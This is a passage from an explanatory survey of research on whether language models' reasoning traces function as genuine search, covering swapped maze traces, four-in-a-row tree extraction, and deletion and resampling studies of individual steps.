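Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its individual steps mostly doesn't. But much of what they call structure is the logical connection between steps. Shuffling the steps, which keeps all of them but can put a correction before the mistake it corrects, removed most of the gain from training. A model can also learn reflective wording without becoming more accurate. After training on traces with 67% of the steps deleted, the model used reflective phrases 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but scored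 slightly lower (53.5%).

The result with corrupted digits is weaker evidence for the pattern view than it first appears. Qwen could already do arithmetic, so the damaged traces may have taught it when to check a result and try something else, which it could then do with correct numbers on new problems. A model can learn from traces with bad content and still use the content of its own traces. The collapse when every digit was random doesn't settle the question, since the model may have learned to write random digits everywhere, including in its answers.

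*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) offers two reasons why training on wrong answers does so little harm. A trace that ends in a wrong answer can still contain many valid steps. Text written by a similar model may also be easier to learn from than text written by a person, because it is closer to what the model being trained would write. In the paper's experiments, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on a mathematics test after training on correct human solutions and up to 23% after training on a larger model's solutions. Even training on the larger model's wrong solutions gave better results than training on the human ones. Human solutions became more useful once a model had paraphrased them, so familiar style does matter.

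On Countdown, however, the correctness of the traces made a large difference. The same model solved 36% of puzzles after training on traces that reached the target and 16% after training on traces that missed it. Two other models showed a similar gap. Part of the gap may come from training on the wrong answers themselves, since the incorrect traces also had wrong answers.

### Traces from the wrong maze

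An experiment with mazes separates the trace from the answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, which always explores the cell with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to cell n, and h(n) is the number of steps from there to the goal if there were no walls. Suppose the start is at (1, 3), the goal is at (2, 5), and the only other open cells are (1, 4), (2, 3) and (1, 5). In the researchers' notation, the trace could be:

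```
create 1 3 c0 c3
close  1 3 c0 c3
create 1 4 c1 c2
create 2 3 c1 c2
close  1 4 c1 c2
create 1 5 c2 c1
close  1 5 c2 c1
create 2 5 c3 c0
close  2 5 c3 c0
```

"Create" adds a cell to the list of cells to explore, "close" marks a cell as explored, and the last two numbers are g and h. The answer is up, up, right. Because A* has exact rules, a program can check each line of the trace, but it cannot do this for the long English traces of a model like DeepSeek-R1.

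The researchers then swapped the traces between mazes. Each training example still had the correct path as its answer, but the trace before it described a search through some other maze. They did this for mazes without loops and for cave-like mazes with loops, and tested each model on new mazes of the kind it had trained on. They also trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding correct paths.

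| Training data | Correct paths | Correct paths after GRPO | Valid traces among correct answers, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes, answers only | 10.0% | not tested | no traces |
| Loop-free mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.7%, 98.2% |
| Loop-free mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Cave-like mazes, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1%, 43.4% |
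| Cave-like mazes, swapped traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0%, 0% |

A model trained on swapped traces can't have been searching the maze in its text, because its traces never described a valid search of the maze it was given. The text still raised its accuracy from 10% to 83%. This is the clearest demonstration that search-like text can help a model without working as a search. The extra tokens may have let the model do more computation in its activations, as the strings of dots apparently did in the New York University experiment.

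The experiment is weaker evidence about the models trained on correct traces. On loop-free mazes, nearly all of their correct answers came after a valid A* search. The validity check is also strict, since a single illegal step in a trace thousands of tokens long fails it, even though a search with an error can still find a correct path. Two models with similar scores may solve the mazes differently, with only one of them helped by its written search.

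When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than meaning. But if meaning made no difference at all, a partial swap shouldn't have lowered accuracy. Perhaps a model can learn to rely on its trace or to do without it, and does worst when the trace is right only part of the time.

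Still, the models trained on correct traces had not learned a general version of A*. On loop-free mazes, they wrote longer traces when A* needed more steps. On cave-like mazes, the model trained only on loop-free mazes showed no such relation. That model was also tested on 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal, which A* solves with almost no work. It solved five of them and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

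### Traces as aids to retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the maze experiments, suggested in an interview with Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this account, the trace could help without being a search, by adding words to the model's context that make a good answer easier to retrieve. Kambhampati compares this to people mumbling to jog their memory, where the words themselves barely matter as long as they help the person remember.

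In *Position*, Kambhampati and colleagues express as an inequality their idea that a trace works like an addition to the prompt. For a task T, a useful trace is any added text A for which

P(the model solves T, given T + A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

The researchers speculate that the text works by making an unfamiliar problem more like the ones the model trained on. Expressions like "hmm" and "wait" would then imitate routines in human writing. The researchers claim that readers shouldn't count on a trace being meaningful, though they don't rule out that it can be.

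The inequality is true on either view. If someone adds "2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5" to the Countdown puzzle, the answer becomes more likely because the text contains a useful result. On the retrieval account, but not the search view, the added text could help just as much without such a result. The swapped mazes show that this is possible for small models trained only on mazes. Kambhampati's group found similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mazes, and when they trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions using incorrect intermediate steps.

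Kambhampati also argues that describing a reasoning process step by step is harder for a language model than guessing the solution, but the reverse seems true for some problems. The solution to a four-number Countdown puzzle is hard to guess, while each line of a written search needs only one calculation. The *Stream of Search* model solved twice as many puzzles as the model that wrote only solutions. Retrieval is more plausible where the training data contains many similar problems with worked solutions, as it does for school mathematics.

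Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, and told Quanta that the model behind the unit distance proof "is reasoning like a human would". Neither Bubeck nor Kambhampati has published a test on the largest models that would show which of the two is right. Everyone the magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially those from small open models, may not apply to the newest models.

### Habits from pretraining

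Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already writes at least occasionally. DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues studied how much four such habits matter: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. After identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Qwen had shown all four habits much more often before training.

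The researchers tested whether the habits caused the difference by training Llama on example solutions that contained them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then did as well as Qwen after the same reinforcement learning, even when every example ended in a wrong answer. But when the examples contained placeholder tokens of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so extra length alone was not enough.

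This seems to conflict with the maze experiment, where irrelevant text helped a great deal. The results may differ because Llama, after training on the examples, wrote its own attempts at new puzzles and was rewarded for correct answers. Checking and backtracking can help there even if the examples that taught them were wrong, because the model fills in its own numbers. Placeholder tokens give it no such habit to build on. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. If backtracking had no effect on the answers, there would be no obvious reason for reinforcement learning to strengthen it.

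The habits are rare even in collections of mathematical web pages. Gandhi and colleagues selected pages that contained them, had a language model rewrite the pages as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, Llama again matched Qwen. Training on an equal amount of mathematical text without the habits produced little improvement. A model can evidently learn the form of search from general mathematical text and later use it on a puzzle.

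Models pick up some habits that have no apparent use. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model without any human-written reasoning examples. The model's traces include remarks such as "brain fart", "wing it" and "nailed it". The reward depended only on the answer and its format, so it did not directly reward these remarks. The researchers think they come from internet forums in the pretraining data.

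The remarks don't reliably match the quality of the reasoning around them. In one trace, the heading "Genius Idea" introduces a claim that two moves are enough to clear a 100 × 100 chessboard, but the moves change only squares in the first row and first column. In another, the model fails to make sense of a question, writes that it will "wing it", and then guesses. That phrase may come from a forum, but it also describes what the model does next, so the origin of a phrase doesn't determine its function in the trace.

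Training can also lengthen a trace for reasons unrelated to the problem. Tang and colleagues found that the model's responses kept getting longer even on easy questions it already answered correctly at the first attempt. In a smaller version of the model, raising the response limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but barely improved the reward. At least some of the rechecking in long traces is therefore probably padding.

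The researchers also measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem was right. This rate rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. They infer that reinforcement learning first uncovers ways of solving problems that the base model rarely used, and then makes the model use them more reliably. If so, the written exploration could originate in pretraining and still become a working method during reinforcement learning.

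*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found backtracking in models that take their intermediate steps in activations instead of words, which suggests that backtracking is not only a habit of writing. A case counted as backtracking if one answer led for at least three steps in a row and a different answer later led for at least three steps and became the final choice. One model backtracked in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of the backtracking cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, so the model seems to have moved away from a superficial match. The new answer was correct only 52% of the time.

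## Extracting the search tree from a trace and comparing it with the decision

A model may have learned useful search habits in training and still ignore the results of its search. One way to test this is to convert a reasoning trace into a search tree, work out which choice the tree favours, and check whether the model made that choice. Chen and colleagues did this for the board game four-in-a-row and found that models choose mostly by how good the position looks right after their own move, even when they have written out what could happen several moves later.

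### Turning traces into trees

Four-in-a-row is a larger version of tic-tac-toe, with a board of 4 rows and 9 columns. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers avoided chess and Go because models have seen so much of both in training that they might play from memory. Psychologists had also built a detailed model of how people play four-in-a-row.

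Each of the 27 models in the tournament played every other model four times, for a total of 1,404 games. Fourteen of the models had readable traces, 9,696 in all. At each turn, a model received the rules and the current position and had to reply with a single square.

GPT-5 then read each trace and listed the moves that the model had explicitly considered, as in this example:

```
[[(2,4), [(1,3)], [(2,2)]], [(0,3)]]
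```

Here the model considered two moves, one at row 2, column 4 and one at row 0, column 3, counting from zero. It also considered two opponent replies to the move at row 2, column 4. A ply is a single move by one player, so this tree has a depth of two plies and a breadth of two first moves.

To check the extraction, a person drew the trees for 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree was identical in 75% of cases and usually off by a single move in the rest. It got the maximum depth right in 98.6% of traces. It missed more of the deep moves than the shallow ones, but it added nearly as many deep moves as it missed, so the extraction doesn't make the traces look much shallower than they are.

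### Four rules for choosing a move

A tree favours a move only if its positions have values. Chen and colleagues took their heuristic from the research on human players. It scores a position s by counting patterns:

h(s) = w₀(c_own − c_opp) + Σ wᵢ(C_own nᵢ,own − C_opp nᵢ,opp)

c measures how close a player's pieces are to the centre, and nᵢ counts how often the player has pattern i, one of four patterns such as three pieces in a line that the other player hasn't blocked. The weights w set how much each feature matters. The pattern counts are multiplied by C for the player whose turn it is and by 1 for the other player. Three unblocked pieces in a line, for example, may be worth more to a player who can complete the line immediately.

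The researchers compared four rules for getting from these scores to a move.

- The *full-tree* rule applies the heuristic only where the written search stops, and carries the values back to the root by minimax. At each position it takes the highest value if the model is to move and the lowest if the opponent is, since the opponent will choose what is worst for the model.
- The *myopic* rule applies the heuristic to the position right after each first move, V(s) = h(s), and ignores everything deeper.
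- The *discount* rule mixes the two. Where the trace looks further, V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γV*, where V* is the minimax choice among the values of the next positions. The weight γ runs from 0, which gives the myopic rule, to 1, which gives the full-tree rule.
- The *no-tree* rule ignores the trace and applies the heuristic to the position after every legal move.

Suppose a trace considers moves A and B, with two replies to each:

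```
A: looks worth 5 right after the move
    reply 1 leads to a position worth 1
    reply 2 leads to a position worth 4
B: looks worth 3 right after the move
    reply 1 leads to a position worth 2
    reply 2 leads to a position worth 3
```

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5 | 3 | A |
| Full-tree | min(1, 4) = 1 | min(2, 3) = 2 | B |
| Discount | 5 − 4γ | 3 − γ | A if γ is below 2/3, B if it is above |

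Models don't always play the highest-valued move, so each rule gives probabilities:

P(move) = e^V(move) / (sum of e^V over all the moves the rule considers)

In the example, the myopic rule gives A a probability of 88% and the full-tree rule gives it 27%. If the model plays A, the myopic rule predicted the move better. The no-tree rule also spreads probability over moves the trace never mentions. If there is one such move and it looks worth 4, the probability of A falls to 67%. Chen and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each language model and each rule, then compared how much probability the rules gave to the moves the model played.

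### Breadth, depth and the best-fitting rule

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b played at two levels of reasoning effort, and at the higher level it wrote larger trees and won more games. Since the model was otherwise identical, the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement. But some of the benefit may have come from reading the board more carefully rather than from considering more moves.

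The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies, with model averages ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. Among models with the same breadth, those that searched deeper did not win noticeably more (p = 0.82), while breadth did predict wins (p = 0.0025). There were only 14 models, and depth and breadth tended to rise together, so these results can't rule out a modest benefit from depth.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When only one of the two rules was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted value of γ was close to zero for every model. However, the tree contained useful information, because the no-tree rule did worse than the others. The models chose among the moves they had written down, and this list was most informative for models that considered only a few moves.

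A heuristic designed around human play might misjudge the positions that models reach deep in their traces. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with 15 more general features, which only count each side's pieces in each line of four squares. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for every model, and γ was zero for ten of them. It was 0.21 and 0.44 for gpt-oss-120b at its high and medium settings, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. Even a weight of 0.44 would leave A ahead of B in the example, by 3.24 to 2.56, but it is large enough that these models may have considered deeper moves to some extent.

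Chen and colleagues also simulated players that followed each rule to check whether their method could tell the rules apart. It identified both rules correctly for 12 of the 13 models and failed for the one with the least data. This makes a statistical accident unlikely, but another rule could still describe the models better than either of these.

The full-tree rule may also have been at a disadvantage because the traces cover some moves in more depth than others. Suppose a trace includes the opponent's best reply to move A but no reply to move B. The rule then compares A after a strong reply with B before any reply, which makes A look worse than it is. The factor C can correct for some of this, but a sensible player would allow for it in other ways too.

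Even the myopic rule accounts for a move's consequences, since it scores the position that the move produces. C was the only fitted weight that predicted how often a model won. The opponent always moves next in the scored positions, so a high C means that the model gives more weight to threats the opponent could carry out on the next turn, such as completing an open three. The heuristic therefore includes some foresight without any search.

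### Deleting parts of the trace

A rule can predict a model's moves without describing how the model chooses them. Chen and colleagues used traces from three models to test whether the text of a trace caused the choice. They first had Claude Opus 4.7 label each paragraph with the candidate move it belonged to and the depth of the moves it mentioned. They then deleted parts of the traces and had the three models choose again almost immediately, with no room for fresh reasoning.

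The researchers always removed the paragraphs announcing the final decision, so the model couldn't simply repeat it. This alone changed at most 2.1% of moves. The table shows how often, as a range across the three models, the move changed when they also removed text about the chosen move or about the rejected move with the most text.

| Also removed | Chosen move | Rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| The whole branch | 32.0–60.2% | 0.0–1.2% |
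| The branch, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 2.5–4.5% | 0.0–2.1% |
| The branch, except paragraphs that mention only first moves or only the opponent's replies | 2.1–3.7% | 0.0–1.7% |

Deleting the chosen branch often changed the move, so the text clearly affects the answer. But nearly all of this effect came from the shallow paragraphs, and restoring deeper ones added almost nothing. In 40–68% of cases, the model made the same move even with the whole chosen branch deleted. It may have worked out the move from the board description at the start of the trace, which the researchers left in, or preferred the move before it wrote anything.

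Deleting only the deeper part of a rejected move's branch is more informative than deleting the whole branch, because removing a losing option shouldn't change the choice under any of the rules. Suppose a model rejected A in the example because of the reply that leads to a position worth 1. Without that reply, A looks like the best move again, so the model should switch to it. Models switched in at most 2.1% of cases.

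However, this test can miss the influence of deep search. A paragraph that says "(2,4) loses" counts as shallow because it mentions only a first move, but the model may have written it because of a line it explored several plies deep. Deleting that line would then make no difference, because the verdict it led to would still be in the trace. A better test would change the outcome of the deep line and have the model regenerate everything after it. Resampling individual sentences, which other researchers have done, comes closer to this.

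The fitted rules weaken this objection. If the written verdicts often reflected the results of deep search, the full-tree rule should have predicted the moves better than it did. Together, the two experiments are fairly strong evidence that these models rarely acted on their deeper lookahead in this game, although neither establishes it alone.

### Possible reasons for ignoring deeper moves

Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep lines may be sensible if the model often gets them wrong. If it has a 0.8 probability of predicting the position correctly after each further move, it gets a line four plies deep right only about 41% of the time, and a choice based on that line could be worse than one based on the position after the first move. One could test this by giving the model an accurate board after every move it imagines. If it was ignoring deep lines because they were unreliable,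 it should then give them more weight.

They also suggest that transformers may be bad at carrying values back through a tree whose parts are scattered over a long text. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, found something similar in single-player puzzles. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to write out searches in Blocksworld, grid navigation and a simplified Sokoban. They compared it with an ordinary search program that used the same model only to score possible moves one at a time, without showing it the rest of the search. The program solved 99.1% to 100% of the puzzles in each domain, while the model that wrote its own search solved 85.9% to 97.3%.

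The program had an advantage because it used real code to work out the result of each move. But in most of the model's failures, its written search had already reached the goal, and the model then copied out the wrong plan. This happened in 74% of its failures in Blocksworld, 94% in navigation and 71% in Sokoban.

In ordinary traces a model may write "let me try something else" without saying which earlier point it is returning to. Kang and colleagues trained another version of the model on the same searches, with a number for each state, along these lines:

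```
from state 0, go up: state 1
from state 1, go left: state 2
from state 1, go right: state 3
```

In the last line, the model goes back to state 1 and tries a different action. With these labels, it solved every test puzzle in Blocksworld and navigation and 89.6% in Sokoban, using fewer steps in all three. Keeping track of the tree is evidently part of the difficulty. This model is tiny, though, and larger ones may need less help.

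Chen and colleagues also suggest that models may respond to conspicuous threats instead of comparing the values of final positions. They point out that thinking takes people time and effort, so people have a reason to stop when it doesn't help them decide. Unless training penalises length, a language model is under little pressure to drop deep lines that it doesn't use, which could explain why the models write them.

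### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues contrast the models' depth of 1.78 plies with a depth of 4 to 6 for people. The human figure comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). A person's search tree can't be observed directly, so the researchers fitted a search program to each person's moves and measured the length of the best line in the trees it built. The program also predicted how long people took to move and where on the board they looked, which suggests that it captured some of their actual planning.

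But the depth for people includes silent lookahead, while the depth for models counts only what they write. Models could also look ahead in their activations, a possibility researchers have investigated in tic-tac-toe.

The estimate of how far ahead people plan may also be too high. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that the players reported looking less far ahead, and that the program behind the estimate plans later moves only loosely. The program also often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and a version that stops sooner gives lower estimates.

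In the original study by van Opheusden and colleagues, thirty people played over five sessions, and their average rating rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which is also used for chess. The study attributes 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns on the board. In a separate experiment, people planned deeper when they had more time per move, but they didn't play any better. These results are more mixed than Chen and colleagues' claim that human expertise rests mainly on deeper search.

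Beginners may be a fairer comparison, since a language model has probably had little practice at four-in-a-row. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of which were new to them. A simulated player that looks only one step ahead generally captured how these people chose their moves. By this standard, the language models choose moves much as human beginners do, although, oddly, they also write out deeper lines.

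### Systematic search and wandering

A trace can also fail as a search before the model makes any decision. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call an exploration systematic if it meets three conditions:

- *Validity*: every step is one that the problem allows.
- *Effectiveness*: the exploration reaches at least one goal.
- *Necessity*: no part can be cut without breaking the chain of steps or losing a goal or a dead end.

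The necessity condition is very strict. A model that checks a correct answer twice fails it. A search may also fail it by leaving a branch half explored because another looks better, as A* normally does. An exploration can therefore be a real search without being systematic in this sense.

The researchers' list of failures is more useful. They collected examples from six reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3.

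| Kind of error | Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Boundary violation | Goes outside the problem, for example by using a number twice when the rules allow it once |
| | Procedure omission | Stops early or skips part of the possibilities |
| | Incorrect backtracking | Returns to the wrong earlier state |
| Unnecessary exploration | State revisitation | Tries something it has already tried |
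| | Infinite self-loop | Repeats the same few steps without making progress |
| Evaluation error | State staleness | Works from a state that is out of date |
| | Execution error | Gets a calculation or a lookup wrong |
| | Unfaithful conclusion | Gives an answer that contradicts or ignores its own trace |

Several of the examples come from the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers. With 12, 13, 2 and 8, one solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it found this solution. QwQ-32B switched about 90 times between two ideas until it ran out of tokens.

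Lu and colleagues also explain why such a model can look competent on easy problems. Suppose that finding a solution takes d two-way decisions and that there are m solutions. At each decision, the model keeps the branch leading to a given solution with probability q, and otherwise overlooks it. Its chance of finding at least one solution is

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

If q is 0.9 and there are ten solutions, the model succeeds almost every time when d is 5, 77% of the time when d is 20, and 15% when d is 40. A benchmark with only shallow problems would not reveal the failures on deeper ones. The formula is not quite accurate, because it assumes that the model overlooks each solution independently, when it actually misses solutions on the same branch together.

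To measure the problem, the researchers asked models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. All six models found a smaller share of the orderings as the total number grew. But like the Tower of Hanoi, this task mainly tests whether a model can write a long list without mistakes. The models are also from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models make these errors.

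### Trees outside board games

Most problems don't have moves as clear as those of a board game like four-in-a-row, so the extractor has to decide what counts as a step, which leaves more room for error. In *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro converts a trace into a tree of partial solutions and records the order in which the reasoning model visited them. It labels each jump between partial solutions as calculating, checking or backtracking. Human reviewers judged about 80% of its trees correct on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems.

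The trees show differences in how models search that can't be seen in their scores. Given the numbers 3, 11, 11 and 12 in the Game of 24, three models found (3 − 11/11) × 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went straight to the answer, Grok 3 Mini did the same and then checked it, and DeepSeek-R1 tried several other combinations first. Across many problems, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini were about equally accurate, but DeepSeek-R1 tried more solutions and Grok 3 Mini got a larger share of its attempts right.

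Zeng and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with the ordinary models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B on the Game of 24. The reasoning models solved more puzzles because they made more attempts and varied them more, though their individual attempts were right about as often as the ordinary models'. This resembles the advantage of breadth in four-in-a-row, and we would expect it if the written attempts help produce the answer. A model can easily check whether an attempt at the Game of 24 has succeeded, so extra attempts are likely to help.

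Variety was useful for choosing among traces. The researchers had a model write three traces for each puzzle and picked the one whose successive attempts were furthest apart in the tree. Compared with a majority vote, this raised accuracy from 76% to 82% for QwQ-32B and from 77% to 84% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

On MATH-500, the best predictor of a right answer was the share of attempted solutions that were correct. Zeng and colleagues take this to mean that following a promising line helps more in mathematics than exploring does. But the finding is close to circular. These problems usually lead to only one or two attempts, so the share that are correct is almost the same thing as getting the answer right.

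Another of their experiments fits the pattern view better. They put examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in the prompts of two ordinary models. With more examples, the models' mix of calculating, checking and backtracking became more like DeepSeek-R1's, but their accuracy on MATH-500 did not consistently improve.

More breadth isn't always better, either. *Re-Search* (2026) reports 1,200 games in which models asked yes-or-no questions to recover research ideas, and models did best with an intermediate breadth. Some of the weaker models kept refining a few ideas even after a "no", while gpt-oss kept opening new ones. Stronger models were much more likely to follow up an idea after a "yes" than after a "no", so they were using the result of one step to choose the next, as a search does. However, the other player supplied these answers, whereas a model reasoning alone has to judge its own ideas.

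Failed branches seem to make wrong answers more likely on mathematics and science questions. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw graphs of traces from ten reasoning models and mark the steps that the models later abandoned. They compared traces by the same model for the same question, so that hard questions wouldn't distort the result. For all ten models, traces with a larger share of abandoned steps were more often wrong. This share predicted errors more consistently than trace length did. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts from such a graph whether the answer is right.

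A trace might contain many abandoned steps simply because the problem was hard for the model. To test whether abandoned branches themselves affect the answer, Feng and colleagues took traces that had ended in wrong answers, cut them off after an abandoned branch, and let the model continue. Then they did the same with the branch removed. The table shows how often the model then reached the right answer in each case.

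| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch replaced by a summary | Branch removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first abandoned branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last abandoned branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first abandoned branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last abandoned branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

In four-in-a-row, by contrast, deleting a rejected branch changed almost nothing. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues made the model choose immediately, while Feng and colleagues let it continue reasoning, so a rejected branch could influence later steps. Feng and colleagues also used only traces that had gone wrong. Cutting almost any part of such a trace might help a little, because it gives the model a chance to take a different path.

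Still, a search should benefit from its failures, or at least not suffer from them, and the idealised search that Wolf and colleagues analysed does benefit. Here the models did best with no record of the failure, and even a short summary of it was no better than leaving it out.

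## Removing and resampling steps to see which ones matter

Deleting a whole failed branch can change an answer without revealing which sentences were responsible. To test single steps, researchers use three procedures.

- *Cutting the trace short.* They stop the trace partway, add a marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record what the model answers.
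- *Deleting or altering a step.* They remove one step, or change a number in it, and have the model answer from the edited trace.
- *Resampling.* They cut the trace just before a step and let the model continue many times, so that it writes a new step and everything after it.

These procedures can give different results for the same sentence. Suppose a Countdown problem asks for 10 from 2, 3 and 5, and the trace contains "Let me try adding 2 and 3", followed by "That gives 5, which leaves 5 and 5." If the experimenter cuts the trace after the first sentence, the model may still answer wrongly, because the trace hasn't yet reached 5 + 5 = 10. Deleting only the first sentence may change nothing, because the second still gives the result of adding 2 and 3. Resampling the first sentence shows whether the model would have tried 2 + 3 anyway.

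### Relevant content, length and style

On the pattern view, a trace might help because it is long or because it sounds like reasoning. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested this with three small Qwen3 models and both gpt-oss models. They cut each trace at 10% intervals and made the model answer immediately. They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 12,032 questions from many academic fields in MMLU-Pro, all multiple-choice. On GPQA Diamond, the models got 31–42% right with no reasoning and 49–73% with their full traces.

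The researchers then replaced the traces with other text of the same length.

| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy compared with no reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Its own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Its own trace with the tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

So neither length nor style accounts for much of the gain. With the swapped mazes, by contrast, irrelevant traces helped a great deal. But the maze models had trained on irrelevant traces, while Qwen3 and gpt-oss had learned to write traces about the question they were given. Another question's trace may also do some of its harm by naming an answer letter that is wrong for the new question.

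A full trace usually contains its own conclusion, which the model can copy. Accuracy rose fastest over the last 40% of the trace, as one would expect if copying played a part. The experiment therefore shows that the answer depends on what the trace contains, but it doesn't show that the model found the answer by searching.

Ballon and colleagues also gave stronger models the beginnings of traces that had led weaker models to wrong GPQA answers. Given the first fifth of such a trace, the stronger models were correct 21–34% of the time when they answered immediately and 43–68% of the time when they could reason further. Given the first four-fifths, they were correct 16–25% and 26–50% of the time. Harder questions may explain part of this fall, because the weaker model was still wrong late in its trace. Even so, further reasoning helped the stronger models abandon a bad approach.

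### Counterfactual importance

When experimenters force an answer, the step that finishes a calculation looks important, even if an earlier sentence led the model to do the calculation. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five hexadecimal digits at four bits each make 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal instead, which gave it 419,430 and then the correct answer, 19.

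When the researchers let the model continue from each sentence, its chance of reaching the correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and jumped at sentence 13. The jump did not appear when they forced the model to answer right away, because at sentence 13 it had only started the conversion.

Their measure, *counterfactual importance*, compares the final answers the model reaches with and without a sentence. They generated 100 continuations (rollouts) with the sentence in place and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence there. From the second group they kept only those in which the new sentence had a different meaning. Then

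importance = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

where q(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a with the original sentence, p(a) is the share with a different one, and the sum runs over all the answers.

Suppose that with sentence 13 in place, 90 of 100 continuations end in 19 and 10 end in 20. When the model rewrites the sentence, 40 of the new versions mean the same as the old one, so the researchers set them aside. Of the other 60 continuations, 18 end in 19 (30%) and 42 end in 20 (70%). The importance is

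0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.1) ≈ 1.03

If the shares without the sentence were 88% and 12%, the importance would be only 0.002. Including the 40 continuations with paraphrases would lower the importance from 1.03 to 0.43 if they split between 19 and 20 in the same proportions as continuations with the original sentence.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, which include backtracking, were the most important. Calculations made up a third of all sentences but mattered less. When importance was measured with forced answers, calculations ranked first. Both results make sense, because a model that has decided to convert a number to decimal will nearly always do the arithmetic unless it is forced to answer first. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model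 showed the same pattern.

Changing the plan affected the answer, which suggests that the answer wasn't settled before the exploration began. But the traces came from only ten mathematics problems, which the researchers chose because the model solved them 25–75% of the time. They also left out sentences written after the answer had settled. The results therefore show which sentences matter while the answer is still open, but not how often it is open. A planning sentence can also determine the answer even if the model chose the plan out of habit.

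### When another step does the same work

If a model works out 19 by two methods in its trace, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged. A test that deletes one step at a time would then make both look useless, although the model needs at least one of them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that its own deletion test has this weakness and would make the steps of a model that reasons by several routes look decorative. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing single steps revealed little, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps.

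Deleting many steps at once can have the opposite result. In *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026), removing the steps that seemed to make little progress lowered accuracy by 5.38%. Merging those steps instead of removing them recovered much of the loss, so some of them probably connected other parts of the argument.

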